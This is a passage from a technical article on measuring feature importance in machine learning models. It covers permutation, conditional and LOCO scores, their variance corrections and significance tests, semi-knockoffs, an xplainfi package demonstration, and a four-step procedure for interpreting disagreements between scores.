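A score varies with the choice of test rows as well as with the shuffling. Suppose a feature matters in 10% of rows, and shuffling it raises the chance of an error in those rows by 0.5, so its score is 0.05. With 100 test rows, the score has a standard error of 0.015 no matter how many times the analyst shuffles, because the share of rows in which the feature matters varies from sample to sample. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) found that the limited number of rows added more variance to permutation scores than the limited number of shuffles did.

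Training is a third source, because a model trained on different rows may use the features differently. An auditor of one deployed classifier can treat that model as fixed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends computing the scores on several fitted models when the goal is instead to learn how a feature relates to the target. Those models still come from only one learning algorithm, and a Rashomon set can contain equally accurate models that rely on other features.

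Analysts usually get several models by repeatedly splitting the same table into training and test rows. The training sets overlap, so the scores resemble each other more than scores from fresh data would, and a simple confidence interval is too narrow. The Nadeau-Bengio correction widens it. For K splits, it replaces the usual variance of the average score, s²/K, with

s² × (1/K + number of test rows / number of training rows)

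where s² is the variance of the scores across the splits. With ten splits and a third of the rows held out each time, the corrected interval is about 2.4 times as wide. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) notes that the correction is valid only under strong assumptions that often fail in practice, but that it still improves the estimate.

Ewald and colleagues describe another check, called PIMP, which estimates the scores a feature would get by chance. The analyst shuffles the labels so that they are unrelated to any feature, retrains the model and computes the permutation scores. She repeats this many times and compares the real score with the scores from the shuffled labels. Even with this check, a useless feature can score highly because it is correlated with a useful one.

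### A test for added information

Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, turn the conditional score into a statistical test, which they call conditional predictive impact. The analyst trains one model and replaces the feature in the test rows with its knockoff. For each row, she subtracts the original loss from the loss with the knockoff. If the average difference is clearly above zero, the feature adds information. With n rows, she calculates

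t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

and compares it with a t-distribution. In the two-feature example, redrawing X1 to fit X2 causes an error in 18% of rows. With 100 rows, the standard error is 0.038, so t is about 4.7, which is strong evidence that X1 matters. For small samples, Watson and Wright instead swap the two losses at random within each row and count how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one.

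Watson and Wright simulated 10,000 data sets of 1,000 rows and applied the test to linear models, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. The test kept false positives at 5% for all four model types and reliably detected strong effects, except when the linear model had to fit a nonlinear relationship. The simulated features followed a normal distribution, for which good knockoffs are easy to construct. Watson and Wright warn that the test can fail if the knockoffs are poor or the model is badly specified.

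The test also works for groups of features. Watson and Wright trained a forest on the activity of 13,064 genes in 94 breast tumours to identify an aggressive subtype, and tested 2,609 sets of related genes. They found 660 significant sets, while two popular methods that look for plain association found 137 and 74. Many of the top sets came from cancer research, which is encouraging. But a test for added information should find fewer sets than a test for association, and 94 tumours are very few for modelling how 13,064 genes vary together, so some of the 660 may be false positives.

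### When a feature has no effect

*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) explains that t-tests can fail for useless features, the ones an analyst wants to screen out. A good model relies less on such a feature as the training data grow, so replacing it changes the loss less and less. The average difference in loss and its standard error then both shrink towards zero. If the model doesn't use the feature at all, every difference is 0, and t is 0 divided by 0.

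Before that point, small errors in the models or the replacement values can distort the result. These errors are normally negligible next to the standard error, but not when the standard error is close to zero. For example, a linear regression with a useless column predicts slightly worse than one without it, because it uses that column to fit noise. With equal numbers of training and test rows, the column's LOCO score is on average about 0.4 standard errors below zero. More data doesn't help, because the score and its standard error shrink at the same rate. This error makes the test too cautious, but other errors can make it too lenient. In Watson and Wright's simulations, LOCO was usually somewhat cautious but gave too many false positives for neural networks on nonlinear data.

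Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing two replacement values with each other instead of with the original. They predict the first from the other features, and the second from the other features and the label, adding a shuffled residual to each prediction. If the feature adds no information about the label, knowing the label doesn't improve the second prediction. Both values then come from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to give the larger loss. If the feature does add information, the second value tends to be closer to the original and to give a smaller loss. In the two-feature example, a value of X1 drawn to fit X2 causes an error in 18% of rows, while one drawn to fit both X2 and the label never causes one.

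The analyst then applies a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution, such as one that counts how often the first loss is larger. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the p-values are valid for any model and any number of rows, provided the analyst knows the true average of the feature given the other features, both with and without the label. Under the same condition, a second version limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. In practice, the analyst has to estimate those averages. They prove that the two loss distributions then get closer as the data grow, but the argument that the error rates still hold rests partly on a conjecture.

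The test can also use the model's training rows, so it doesn't need separate test rows. A model may have memorised its training rows, in which case the original values would beat any replacement, even for a useless feature. This test compares two replacements, so neither has that advantage. In simulations with 300 rows and 50 features, it found more real effects than a similar test that had to hold out data, while still controlling false positives. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also applied it to the breast tumour data after adding a useless artificial feature correlated with the real ones. The test found important features without flagging the artificial one too often.

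The guarantee is about the data, and the model is used only to compute the losses. A classifier can depend on a feature that adds no information, so an auditor can't conclude from a non-significant result that the classifier doesn't use the feature.

### Four features in xplainfi

The R package *xplainfi*, by Burk and colleagues, implements most of these methods. It computes permutation, conditional and LOCO scores for single features and for groups. It also computes SAGE values, which use the Shapley formula to divide the model's overall performance among its features. The package can analyse one trained model or retrain it on many splits.

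Burk and colleagues demonstrate it on 5,000 simulated rows in which the outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. The features x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and x₄ is unrelated to everything. They trained random forests and got these results:

| Feature | Permutation score | Conditional score | p-value, conditional | LOCO score | p-value, LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6.67 | 3.06 | below 0.001 | 0.753 | below 0.001 |
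| x₂ | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| x₃ | 1.82 | 1.87 | below 0.001 | 0.498 | below 0.001 |
| x₄ | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

The forest uses x₂ a little, probably as a substitute for x₁, but the test of conditional predictive impact correctly finds no clear sign that x₂ adds information. The LOCO test gives tiny p-values for all four features, including the two that have no effect. It compares two particular forests, which can differ for reasons unrelated to the missing feature. A likely reason here is that, by default, the number of columns the software picks from at each split is the square root of the total, rounded down. That is two columns when there are four but only one when there are three, so deleting even a useless column can make the forest worse.

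The package offers the Nadeau-Bengio correction for scores from repeated splits. Burk and colleagues note that researchers have evaluated it mainly for permutation scores, and that the corrected intervals are still imperfect. The package can also report uncorrected intervals for comparison, but they are not valid for inference.

Testing many features raises the chance of a false positive. With 30 useless features and a 5% significance level, an analyst should expect 1.5 false positives on average. Burk and colleagues recommend limiting the expected share of false positives among the features found significant in exploratory work, and the chance of even one false positive in confirmatory work. *xplainfi* can adjust the p-values for either purpose.

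### A working procedure

An analyst can combine these methods in four steps:

1. **State the question.** To find out what a deployed classifier uses, keep it fixed. To learn about the data, train several accurate models and include the variation between them.
2. **Inspect the dependence between features.** Plot pairs of features as well as computing correlations, and use the TRIP test if the model is a forest with few features. Put near-copies in groups.
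3. **Compute two kinds of score.** Use permutation scores and either conditional or LOCO scores, on the same held-out rows, for single features and for groups.
4. **Interpret any disagreement.** The table lists the common patterns and what to check next.

| Permutation score | Conditional or LOCO score | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | the model uses the feature, and the others don't fully replace it | none, if the intervals exclude zero |
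| high | near zero | other features carry the same information, or impossible rows raised the permutation score | shuffle the related features together |
| near zero | near zero | the feature doesn't help, or its near-copies hide its role | shuffle the related features together |
| near zero | LOCO clearly above zero | the two trained models differ for another reason | retrain with other random seeds and the same settings |

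A joint shuffle helps interpret the second pattern. If the group also scores near zero, the high single score probably came from impossible rows, as with the model that outputs the difference between two identical features. If the group scores high, the model uses information in the group, but the single score may still be inflated. For example, with the bank's classifier that rejects mismatched salaries, the high joint score for the two salary columns is justified, but the euro column's high single score comes from impossible rows. The analyst has to check the classifier's decisions on the shuffled rows to detect this.
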